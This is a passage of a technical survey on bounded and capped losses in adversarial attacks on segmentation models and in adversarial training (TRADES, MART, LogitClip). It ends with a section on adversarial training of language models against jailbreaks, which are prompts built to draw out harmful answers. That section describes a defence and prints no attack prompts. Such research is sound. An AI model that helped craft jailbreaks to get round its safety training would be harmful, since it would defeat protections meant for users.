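The last factor is the derivative of cross-entropy. Tsallis cross-entropy therefore multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by $p_y^{1-q}$. Since an input's weight under cross-entropy is $1-p_y$, its weight here is $p_y^{1-q}(1-p_y)$. To find the peak, set the derivative of the logarithm of this weight to zero:

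$$\frac{1-q}{p_y} = \frac{1}{1-p_y} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_y^\star = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

With $q=0$, the loss is $1-p_y$, the total probability that the model gives to the wrong classes, and it has an upper limit of 1. The weight is $p_y(1-p_y)$, which peaks at $p_y=0.5$, so the attack concentrates on pixels with uncertain predictions. With $q=-1$, the loss is $(1-p_y^2)/2$ and has an upper limit of 0.5. The weight is $p_y^2(1-p_y)$, which peaks at $p_y=2/3$, where the prediction is always correct.

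The next table compares the weights, assuming that one rival class holds all the remaining probability. Each column is scaled so that its highest possible value is 1. This doesn't affect the attack, because PGD uses only the sign of the sum, which stays the same when every weight is multiplied by the same positive number. The CosPGD column treats the similarity as a constant.

| True-class probability | Cross-entropy | Masked | CosPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Tsallis, q = 0 | Tsallis, q = −1 |
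|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.0007 |

Jensen-Shannon is the mildest of these changes. Its weight peaks near $p_y=0.32$, and a pixel at $p_y=0.1$ still gets 0.70 of the peak weight. CosPGD and Tsallis with $q=0$ are nearly the same attack in the two-class case. None of the losses gives much weight to pixels that are correct at 0.99, since all of them keep the factor $1-p_y$. They reduce the weight of fooled pixels, but a pixel at 0.9 still has about eight to ten times the weight of one at 0.99, whereas the margin hinge would weight both equally.

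The earlier example of ten images works equally well with ten pixels. Option A fools two of them with extreme confidence and leaves eight at 0.9, and option B leaves all ten wrong at 0.1:

| Loss | Upper limit per pixel, ten classes | Mean, option A | Mean, option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 4.23 | 2.30 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.30 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
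| Tsallis, q = 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Tsallis, q = −1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The Jensen-Shannon and Tsallis losses rank the options correctly. Masked cross-entropy is bounded but ranks them in the wrong order, so an attacker who uses it should choose between finished perturbations by counting the misclassified pixels.

### Comparing the attacks

Croce and colleagues gave every attack 300 iterations. The table shows the share of Pascal VOC pixels that two UPerNet segmentation models classified correctly under attack. One model was trained without a defence and the other was trained adversarially. The perturbation limits are on the 0 to 255 scale. The last column has results from Matyasko and colleagues for the adversarially trained model.

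| Attack | Undefended, ε = 0.5 | Robust, ε = 4 | Robust, ε = 12 | Robust, ε = 12, same optimiser for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 53.1% |
| CosPGD | 46.9% | 89.0% | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| SegPGD | 43.0% | 88.7% | 45.3% | 35.9% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 36.7% | 88.7% | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 33.2% | 89.2% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Tsallis, changing q | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 30.7% |

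The first three columns overstate the advantage of the new losses because Croce and colleagues ran SegPGD and CosPGD with plain PGD, but their own losses with APGD and a shrinking perturbation limit. This scheme runs 90 iterations at twice the allowed size and 90 at one and a half times, then projects the result back to the allowed size for the final 120. It made nearly every loss they tried more effective. When Matyasko and colleagues used the scheme for all the attacks, SegPGD and CosPGD both overtook Jensen-Shannon on the robust model at $\varepsilon=12$. Masked cross-entropy remained stronger than all three.

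CosPGD was also handicapped because Croce and colleagues computed its similarity after applying a sigmoid to each logit separately, instead of the softmax in the formula above. For a fooled pixel with a logit of 2 for the true class and 6 for a single rival, the softmax version gives a factor of 0.02, but the sigmoid version gives 0.66, because the sigmoid of 2 is already 0.88. Agnihotri and colleagues compared the two versions on a robust UPerNet released by Croce and colleagues, using APGD for both. At $\varepsilon=12$, the sigmoid version left 47.4% of pixels correct and the softmax version left 34.6%. If both papers attacked the same model, the optimiser accounts for about 9 percentage points of CosPGD's poor result and the sigmoid for about 13.

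At $\varepsilon=4$, the choice of loss makes almost no difference on the robust model, because perturbations of that size cannot change its predictions for most pixels.

Masked cross-entropy works surprisingly well, given that Gu and colleagues warned about ignoring fooled pixels. Croce and colleagues found it was the best single attack on pixel accuracy in 11 of 18 settings, mostly at larger perturbation sizes. They conjecture that a large perturbation pushes fooled pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely revert. With a small perturbation, many pixels stay close to the boundary, and the more gradual Jensen-Shannon loss does better. Gu and colleagues also used a different optimiser, PGD with a fixed step size, which may explain part of the disagreement.

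Matyasko and colleagues' tests of fixed values of $q$ fit that conjecture. On the robust Pascal VOC model, the pixel accuracy under attack was:

| q | Probability with the most weight | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 90.0% | 76.4% | 32.3% |
| −2 | 0.75 | 89.7% | 75.1% | 31.6% |
| −1 | 0.67 | 89.3% | 73.9% | 31.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 88.9% | 73.1% | 34.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 88.8% | 73.9% | 38.5% |
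| 1 (cross-entropy) | 0 | 89.0% | 77.4% | 52.4% |
| Strongest result across values of q | | 88.6% | 71.2% | 27.2% |

At $\varepsilon=12$, replacing cross-entropy with the best fixed $q$ lowers accuracy by 21 points. The best $q$ falls from 0.5 to 0 to −1 as the perturbation grows, probably because a larger perturbation can flip pixels that the model classifies more confidently. The same sequence appears on ADE20K, a data set with 150 classes, but not on Cityscapes.

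The last row shows that different values of $q$ succeed on different images. Matyasko and colleagues therefore vary $q$ within one attack, which they call TsallisPGD. They tried six linear schedules on validation data and chose the one that raises $q$ from −2 to 1. The weights peak at 0.75 at the start, at 0.6 halfway through and at 0 at the end, where the loss is cross-entropy. Like SegPGD, the attack first focuses on pixels that are still classified correctly and ends by treating fooled pixels as plain PGD does.

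TsallisPGD had the best average rank, 1.38, when six attacks were ranked by how far each reduced pixel accuracy across 21 combinations of data set, model and perturbation size. Masked cross-entropy followed at 2.43, then CosPGD at 2.81, Jensen-Shannon at 3.71, SegPGD at 4.05 and cross-entropy at 5.95. These ranks don't show how large the differences were. At $\varepsilon=8$ on one robust ADE20K model, TsallisPGD left 27.5% of pixels correct, CosPGD 27.6% and cross-entropy 35.2%, so replacing plain cross-entropy mattered much more there than which of the two replacements was used. None of these comparisons includes cross-entropy with a simple cap on each pixel's loss.

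### Do stronger attacks train more robust models?

Croce and colleagues tried their new losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy, even though a stronger attack should give training more useful examples for the same number of steps. They don't report the figures or specify whether they changed the attack loss, the training loss or both. Their appendix describes only the procedure they finally used, which uses PGD with cross-entropy as the attack loss.

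Their explanation suggests that they changed at least the training loss. They expected the result because the properties that make the Jensen-Shannon divergence good for attacks also make it bad for training. Its gradient vanishes on confident errors, so a model that minimised it would learn little from its worst mistakes. This reason wouldn't apply if only the attacker used the divergence and the model still minimised cross-entropy, so the negative result is weak evidence against changing the attack loss alone.

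Gu and colleagues did change the attack loss alone. They split each batch in half, perturbed one half with SegPGD, and trained the model on the ordinary cross-entropy of both halves. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the mIoU of PSPNet was:

| Data set | Attack steps in training | Trained with PGD | Trained with SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 3 | 13.89% | 14.49% |
| Pascal VOC | 7 | 16.97% | 19.23% |
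| Cityscapes | 3 | 3.95% | 13.04% |
| Cityscapes | 7 | 22.80% | 23.13% |

SegPGD training does better in every row, but the gain exceeds 3 points in only one. On Cityscapes, using seven PGD steps instead of three adds almost 19 points, twice the gain from changing the loss at three steps. Weaker attacks also make the gains from SegPGD training look larger. The gain in the first row is 0.6 points, but it was 6.6 points under a ten-step attack. When Gu and colleagues attacked the Pascal VOC models with 100 steps of SegPGD instead, the gains were 0.7 and 0.8 points.

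Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, repeated the comparison with much stronger tests. They ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most successful result. With half-clean batches, models trained with either method had at most 0.51% pixel accuracy, so the gains that Gu and colleagues reported disappeared. They then trained models on perturbed images only, with otherwise identical settings for the two methods, and SegPGD was clearly better:

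| Model and data set | Accuracy, PGD training | Accuracy, SegPGD training | mIoU, PGD training | mIoU, SegPGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Pascal VOC | 39.25% | 46.15% | 5.37% | 5.88% |
| DeepLabV3, Pascal VOC | 46.16% | 48.04% | 5.70% | 6.20% |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 51.45% | 69.84% | 16.37% | 20.29% |
| DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | 48.38% | 68.76% | 15.73% | 20.72% |

This is the best evidence that a better attack loss can improve training, because only the attack differs between the two methods and the test doesn't depend on a single loss. The Cityscapes gains are also too large to dismiss easily, even with only one model per configuration. On Pascal VOC, however, nearly all of PSPNet's improvement is in the background, which makes up 74% of the pixels. Accuracy on the objects rose only from 8.15% to 9.06%. Both methods also severely reduced performance on clean images. PSPNet's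 clean mIoU on Pascal VOC was 68.9% with ordinary training, and 24.3% and 23.3% with the two kinds of adversarial training.

Halmosi and colleagues point out that pixel accuracy can hide the loss of small objects. In one of Croce and colleagues' robust models, attacks often removed small birds from the predicted segmentation but left a large one mostly intact. The model's mIoU under attack was 32.8% when computed over the whole data set, but 13.2% when computed for each image and then averaged. An attack loss summed over pixels also gives large objects more weight, because they contribute more terms. The balanced masked loss corrects for rare classes, but not for small objects of a common class.

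A later comparison doesn't confirm the benefit of SegPGD. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on each of two data sets, with three or seven attack steps. Under 20-step PGD, SegPGD training gave a lower mIoU than PGD training in seven of the eight cases, and CosPGD training did so in four. But the tests were weak, and 20-step PGD resembles the attack that the PGD-trained models were trained against. The training loss also combined clean and perturbed images, as did the half-clean training that gave no robustness under Halmosi and colleagues' attacks.

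Training with EroSeg, Song and colleagues' own attack, did beat PGD training in all eight cases, by 0.6 to 3.9 points. EroSeg starts with correctly classified pixels whose highest class probability is below 0.8 and raises this threshold at every step, to 0.91 after one step and 0.98 after three. TsallisPGD moves in roughly the opposite direction, from high-confidence pixels to low-confidence ones. EroSeg also weights object pixels more heavily than background ones (0.7 to 0.3), so the order in which it reaches the pixels may not be the cause of the improvement.

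Park, Park and Shin (2025), in *FSPGD*, replace the loss on the predictions with cosine similarities, which are also bounded, between the network's internal features. Their attack makes the features of the perturbed image differ from those of the clean image, and makes the features of separate objects of the same class less alike. They report that training on these examples improves robustness to attacks not used in training. This provides little evidence about bounding in particular, since their method changes much more than the upper limit of the loss. Matyasko and colleagues leave training with TsallisPGD to future work.

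The starting weights can matter far more than the attack loss. Croce and colleagues usually initialised part of the network from an ImageNet classifier, and compared an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one. All these models trained for 50 epochs on Pascal VOC against PGD with cross-entropy:

| Starting classifier | Attack steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, ε = 4 | Accuracy, ε = 8 |
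|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 93.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 92.9% | 86.7% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 91.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Robust | 5 | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% |

With two attack steps, starting from a robust classifier raises accuracy at $\varepsilon=4$ by 84 points, even though the attacker still maximises unbounded cross-entropy. Someone training a robust segmentation model should therefore start from a robust classifier and use enough attack steps before experimenting with the attack loss.

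## Choosing the loss that the model minimises

Capping the loss does not weaken the attack on an input that the model already misclassifies, because the attack has already succeeded. If the model minimises the same capped loss, however, that input no longer contributes to the weight update, even though it is one of those the model gets most wrong.

### The same gradient for the attacker and the model

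The attacker and the model's optimiser both start from the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. The attacker backpropagates it to the pixels and changes them to increase the loss, while the optimiser backpropagates it to the weights and changes them to reduce it. The next table gives the derivative with respect to the cat logit for the earlier picture of a cat, where the other classes are dog and truck. It covers cross-entropy, cross-entropy capped at 1.61, and the smooth bounded loss $1-p_y$, which is the Tsallis loss with $q=0$.

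| Case | Probability of cat | Cross-entropy | Capped at 1.61 | $1-p_y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.22 |
| Mild error | 0.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.22 |
| Confident error | 0.00005 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.00005 |

The small values in the last row help an attacker with a shared perturbation, since the other images then determine the next step. When the model is trained, they leave its worst mistake almost uncorrected. Cross-entropy raises the cat's logit with nearly its maximum gradient, while the capped loss has zero gradient and the gradient of $1-p_y$ is about 22,000 times smaller than that of cross-entropy.

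Small gradients also do more harm in training than in an attack. PGD takes a full step even when the gradient is tiny, but stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to update the weights, takes a step proportional to the gradient. An image whose gradient is 22,000 times smaller therefore has 22,000 times less influence on the model.

The difference is largest at the start of training. A cap of 1.61 on the attack loss only delays the attack, because an untrained ten-class model can still learn from randomly perturbed images. If the training loss has the same cap, no image produces a gradient and the model never starts learning. If the training loss is $1-p_y$, the model does start learning, but the gradient is a tenth of the cross-entropy gradient, or a thousandth if there are 1,000 classes.

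The inputs that a bounded loss neglects seem to matter a great deal for robustness. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, adversarially trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and found that it misclassified 13% of the training images even without a perturbation. They then retrained the network several times, each time changing the treatment of either those images or an equal number of correctly classified ones:

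| Change | Misclassified images | Correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation in training | Robustness drops sharply | Robustness drops slightly |
| One-step attack instead of ten-step PGD | Hardly any effect | Robustness drops |
| Extra term in the training loss | Robustness improves clearly | Robustness improves less |

For the hardest images, the training loss mattered more than the strength of the attack. Wang and colleagues did not try a bounded loss, but a cap would remove many of these images from training. Their result also fits what Croce and colleagues found in segmentation, where the Jensen-Shannon divergence strengthened attacks but did not improve training.

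### Plain cross-entropy, TRADES and MART

Plain adversarial training minimises the cross-entropy on the perturbed input, $-\log p_y(x+\delta)$. Two well-known alternatives, TRADES and MART, add a term that compares the model's predictions before and after the perturbation. They measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D = \sum_{k} p_k(x)\,\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x+\delta)},$$

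which is zero when the two predictions agree and has no upper limit.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derived TRADES by splitting the error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without a perturbation. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary.

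The two parts can conflict. Suppose that inputs lie on a line and the true class alternates at intervals of length $\varepsilon$. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring interval and so cause an error every time. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half of the inputs, and no attack can make it worse. TRADES has one term for each kind of error, with a weight $w$ to balance them:

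$$L_{TRADES} = -\log p_y(x) + w\,D$$

The attack loss changes too. The attacker maximises $D$, without using the label, and has to start from a slightly shifted input because the gradient of $D$ is zero at the clean one. Raising $w$ trades clean accuracy for robustness, as Zhang and colleagues found with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD:

| Weight $w$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
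|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The usual choice on CIFAR-10 is $w=6$, which *SORA* (2026) still uses.

In TRADES, the clean prediction acts as a soft label for the perturbed input. The derivative of $D$ with respect to the perturbed input's logit for class $k$ is $p_k(x+\delta)-p_k(x)$, so minimising $D$ moves the perturbed prediction towards the clean one, even if the clean one is wrong. Only the cross-entropy on the clean input trains the model towards the true class.

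MART, the method of Wang and colleagues, goes back to cross-entropy on the perturbed input and adds two things:

$$L_{MART} = -\log p_y(x+\delta) - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x+\delta)\Big) + w\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,D$$

The second term is a margin term, which penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class. The factor $1-p_y(x)$ gives the divergence more weight when the model classifies the clean input wrongly or with low confidence. The attack is ordinary PGD on cross-entropy.

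The cat picture shows what the factor does. Suppose that the perturbed picture is the confident error from the table above, and that the clean picture is either the correct case or the mild error. With $w=6$, the losses are:

| Training loss | Clean picture correct | Clean picture misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| TRADES | 38.6 | 19.7 |
| MART | 28.8 | 28.4 |

The TRADES loss halves when the model also misclassifies the clean picture, because the clean prediction already favours "dog", which makes the divergence smaller. In MART, the factor rises from 0.33 to 0.67, which makes up for almost all of the difference.

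MART's factor, which can't exceed 1, is the only bounded part of these losses. The cross-entropy terms grow without limit as the true class's probability approaches zero, and the margin term does so as a wrong class's probability approaches one. $D$ grows without limit when the perturbation removes almost all the probability from a class that the clean prediction favoured. MART penalises a confident error more than plain cross-entropy does, because its margin term adds to the loss. On the perturbed picture, it adds 6.0 to the loss of 10.0.

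Wang and colleagues removed or replaced the parts of MART one at a time. Robustness fell when they dropped the factor, the divergence, or the margin term that MART adds to cross-entropy. Maximising the divergence in the attack, as TRADES does, did not help.

### How much the training loss changes robust accuracy

The original TRADES results made the training loss look very important. A TRADES model had 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. But the two models also differed in their training settings. When Wang and colleagues trained the same type of network, WRN-34-10, with each method and kept the best checkpoint, the gap was much smaller:

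| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.30% | 52.68% | 50.73% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 51.98% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 54.58% |

TRADES outperforms plain training by 3.7 points under PGD but by only 1.3 under C&W, which is PGD on the Carlini-Wagner margin loss.

A more recent comparison is less favourable to both methods. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues trained two networks on each of two data sets and attacked all the models in the same way:

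| Data and network | Attack | Plain | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 45.80% | 48.78% | 51.30% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | C&W | 44.94% | 45.91% | 47.02% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 46.54% | 44.38% | 46.83% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | C&W | 44.33% | 40.82% | 42.29% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 22.48% | 26.74% | 26.88% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | C&W | 21.18% | 22.66% | 23.51% |
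| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 24.04% | 23.01% | 24.67% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | C&W | 22.00% | 19.18% | 21.15% |

MART beats plain training in all four settings under PGD, but only on the smaller network under C&W. Its clean accuracy is also 2.4 to 6.9 points lower. On the larger network, plain cross-entropy is the best of the three against C&W on both data sets.

The gains of TRADES and MART shrink when the attacker switches from cross-entropy to a margin loss, which suggests that they come partly from making cross-entropy attacks less effective. TRADES also lost its advantage in the comparison with BETA in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, where it led plain training by 1.9 points under 40-step PGD but trailed it by 1.0 under APGD. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites work showing that TRADES masks gradients under some settings. Wang and colleagues found no sign of masking in MART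 when they tested it with transferred examples and a gradient-free attack. However, neither test measures how much of MART's gain a stronger gradient attack would remove.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a harder test than PGD. It lists an accuracy of 59.53% for a 2019 CIFAR-10 model that Carmon and colleagues trained with the TRADES loss and additional unlabelled images. Under 20-step PGD, Wang and colleagues report 63.10% for that method and 65.04% for MART, both with the same amount of additional data as Carmon and colleagues used. MART's lead of 1.9 points is smaller than the amount by which PGD seems to overstate the accuracy of the TRADES model.

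Recent accuracies under AutoAttack are similar for ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 without additional data. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 50.09% for AWP, a 2020 method that perturbs the weights as well as the inputs, and 49.40% for SOVR, a 2023 method that changes the training loss for some inputs. Pang and colleagues had reached 49.24% with plain adversarial training and smoothed labels. The training settings differ between these papers, so the order means little, but a new training loss has not brought a large gain on this network.

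*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) uses theorems about surrogate losses to design a loss that outperformed TRADES in a direct comparison. With a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, it averaged 55.79% accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, compared with 55.19% for TRADES, and clean accuracy was about the same. The standard deviations were 0.06 and 0.23 points respectively, so the gain is probably real but small.

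### Giving the hardest inputs less weight

The 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues, probabilistic adversarial training (PAT), does the opposite of MART by giving less weight to inputs with a high loss. They want a model that withstands most perturbations of a given size, and are willing to give up some accuracy under the worst one. PAT multiplies the cross-entropy $L_i$ of each perturbed input by a weight proportional to

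$$\exp(-\beta L_i) = p_y^{\,\beta},$$

where the second form follows because $L_i = -\log p_y$. It treats the weights as constants when updating the model.

The weights turn cross-entropy into a bounded loss, although Zhang and colleagues don't present it this way. The weights multiply the cross-entropy gradient by $p_y^{\,\beta}$, which gives the gradient of the Tsallis loss with $q = 1-\beta$, and that loss never exceeds $1/\beta$. With $\beta=1$ the loss would be $1-p_y$. PAT also divides the weights by their sum over the mini-batch, which scales every gradient in the batch equally.

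Zhang and colleagues suggest a much smaller value, such as $\beta=0.001$, because a large one would reduce the weights of important hard examples almost to zero. The upper limit is then 1,000, and an input with a loss of 10 keeps 99% of its weight, so the training loss is still unbounded for practical purposes.

They also added the weights to ordinary PGD training, which comes closer than their full method to a controlled test of a bounded training loss. The results, as accuracy under PGD, were:

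| Data and network | Without the weights | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45.80% | 45.81% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 46.54% | 45.11% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 22.48% | 23.42% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 24.04% | 22.74% |

If $\beta$ was near 0.001, a change this slight is unlikely to have caused a rise of 0.9 points in one case and falls of 1.3 and 1.4 points in two others. These differences may just be variation between training runs. A larger $\beta$ would test bounding properly, but it would carry the risk that Zhang and colleagues warn about.

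### Wrong labels as a reason to bound the training loss

The best argument for a bounded training loss is that some labels are wrong. If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", a good model gives "cat" a very low probability, and cross-entropy then pushes the model strongly towards the wrong answer. A loss that ignores extreme errors would keep the wrong label from influencing the model.

Adversarial training may create wrong labels even when the original data have none. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) point out that a perturbation can make an image more ambiguous, while the training algorithm copies the label of the clean image. If 10% of people would label the perturbed image differently, the copied label is wrong about 10% of the time. They prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. For small perturbations, this bound grows in proportion to the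 perturbation size and to the ambiguity of the original data.

They also tested whether such labels could explain robust overfitting. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, by up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and used ordinary training to fit a network to these fixed images. The network overfitted markedly. Random noise didn't cause overfitting, even at a size of 80, presumably because it doesn't move an image towards another class. In adversarial training, overfitting weakened with smaller perturbations and with less ambiguous images, as the theory predicts.

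Fitting wrong labels can make a model easier to attack. In experiments on simple image data, *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that error under attack rose sharply as the share of wrong labels grew, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly.

Dong and colleagues, however, replace the copied labels with soft labels based on the predictions of an adversarially trained model, rather than bounding the loss. Soft labels can represent the ambiguity of an image, whereas a bounded loss would only reduce the image's influence on training.

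### LogitClip

Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction*, bound the training loss without cutting off its gradient. Their method, LogitClip, shortens the vector of logits $z$ when its length exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and computes cross-entropy from the result:

$$\mathrm{clip}_\tau(z) = \begin{cases}\tau\, z/\lVert z\rVert & \text{if } \lVert z\rVert \ge \tau\\ z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

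Shortening the vector keeps the order of the logits, so the prediction stays the same. No clipped logit lies outside the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, so no two differ by more than $2\tau$, and the loss satisfies

$$\log\big(1+(K-1)e^{-2\tau}\big) \;\le\; L \;\le\; \log\big(1+(K-1)e^{2\tau}\big)$$

For ten classes, this gives:

| Threshold τ | Lowest possible loss is at least | Highest possible loss is at most |
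|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 4.21 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 6.20 |

A low threshold limits the influence of wrong labels but also keeps the loss high on correct answers. Wei and colleagues found that too low a threshold makes the model underfit.

The model is confidently wrong about the cat picture, with logits of −4, 6 and 0. LogitClip with $\tau=2$ shortens this logit vector from a length of 7.2 to 2, which gives logits of −1.1, 1.7 and 0 and lowers the loss from 10.0 to 3.0. The gradient with respect to the original logits has a length of 0.11, about 13 times smaller than under plain cross-entropy. The model can still learn from the picture, whereas capping the loss at 1.61 would leave no gradient, and using $1-p_y$ as the loss would leave almost none.

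Clipping each logit separately to the range from −2 to 2 would also bound the loss, but the gradients for "cat" and "dog" would vanish because both logits are outside the range. Wei and colleagues found that separate clipping helped less than shortening the whole vector, particularly with realistic labelling errors.

Their theory compares a model that minimises the clipped loss on wrong labels with one that minimises it on correct labels. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, then on correctly labelled data the first model's average loss exceeds the second's by at most

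$$\frac{\eta K}{(1-\eta)K-1}\,A,$$

where $A$ is the difference between the two limits on the loss. With ten classes, $\tau=1$ and 20% wrong labels, the excess is at most 0.98. With 50% wrong labels, the formula allows an excess of 4.27, which is more than $A$ itself (3.42) and therefore guarantees nothing. For ten classes, the bound is informative only up to an error rate of 45%.

The measured gains are large even where the theorem is uninformative. The next table shows test accuracy after training on wrong labels. MAE is mean absolute error, which equals $2(1-p_y)$. GCE is generalised cross-entropy, a bounded loss. In these experiments it is the Tsallis loss with $q=0.3$.

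| Training loss | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong | CIFAR-10, 50% wrong | CIFAR-10, real labelling errors | CIFAR-100, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.73% | 70.88% | 72.85% | 47.07% |
| Cross-entropy with LogitClip | 91.62% | 84.37% | 82.06% | 63.16% |
| MAE | 88.92% | 75.73% | 53.26% | Not reported |
| GCE | 90.58% | 85.51% | 81.38% | 9.10% |
| GCE with LogitClip | 91.21% | 85.90% | 82.44% | 62.14% |

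A bound on the loss is not enough by itself. MAE does almost 20 points worse than cross-entropy on real labelling errors, and GCE collapses on CIFAR-100. With 100 classes, an untrained model gives the true class a probability of about 0.01, where GCE's gradient is only 4% of cross-entropy's. LogitClip prevents the collapse, probably because it keeps the probabilities away from zero. On WebVision, a set of images with labels collected from the web, GCE reached 57.3%, cross-entropy 62.6%, and cross-entropy with LogitClip 65.1%.

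*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) found that networks can overfit wrong labels even when trained with MAE, a bounded loss. The theory behind such losses describes the best possible solution given unlimited data, and is little guide to what a large network does with a finite training set.

Wei and colleagues tested LogitClip on wrong labels in ordinary training, so whether it would help adversarial training is an open question. There is reason to doubt that the gains would carry over. In their data, a very high loss often indicates a wrong label. In adversarial training, the attacker raises the loss on purpose, so a high loss usually means that the attack succeeded and that the model needs to learn from the input. A model with 50% robust accuracy misclassifies half of its perturbed inputs, and most of their labels are correct. The results of Wang and colleagues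 on misclassified images support the same doubt.

One recent adversarial training method uses bounded logits, but the bound is too high to show whether bounding them helps. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. They noticed that attacks often make CLIP more confident in its answers, so they train it to keep its preferences among the classes and its overall confidence similar on clean and perturbed images.

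CLIP's logits are cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, divided by a constant. Lu and colleagues use a constant of 0.07, so two logits can differ by at most 28.6, and with ten classes the cross-entropy can't exceed 30.8. In option A, the concentrated attack on ten images, the loss on each of the two fooled images is 20.7, which is below this limit, so the limit would not have prevented even that attack.

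### Language models

In adversarial training of language models, a training loss can also be unbounded in the other direction, so that the model can keep lowering it without limit. The attacks here are jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer that it would otherwise refuse to give. They are targeted, because the attacker tries to raise the probability of one particular harmful answer $\hat y$. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, train the model to give a safe answer $y$ instead:

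$$\min_\theta\; \underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta)}_{\text{toward loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)}_{\text{away loss}}$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, and $\delta$ perturbs the vectors that represent the words of the prompt. Finding such a perturbation takes far less compute than searching for a jailbreak prompt.

The away loss has no lower limit, unlike the toward loss, which can't fall below zero. Cutting the probability of the harmful answer from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ lowers the away loss by 13.8, although the model was already very unlikely to give that answer. That drop would outweigh a rise in the toward loss from 0.1 to 10, which would make the safe answer extremely improbable. To prevent this, training also includes ordinary conversations, and Xhonneux and colleagues stop rewarding the model for lowering either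 loss once it is low enough.

Their stated aim is to avoid over-optimising, which calls for a loss that flattens below a cut-off $c$. If $L'$ is the original toward or away loss, this is

$$L = \begin{cases} L' & \text{if } L' \ge c\\ 0.999\,c + 0.001\,L' & \text{if } L' < c\end{cases}$$

The formula in the paper has the inequality reversed, so the loss flattens above $c$. This would almost remove the gradient from the worst cases, as a cap on cross-entropy does. The loss in the version above isn't strictly bounded, but below the cut-off the model gains 1,000 times less from any further reduction.

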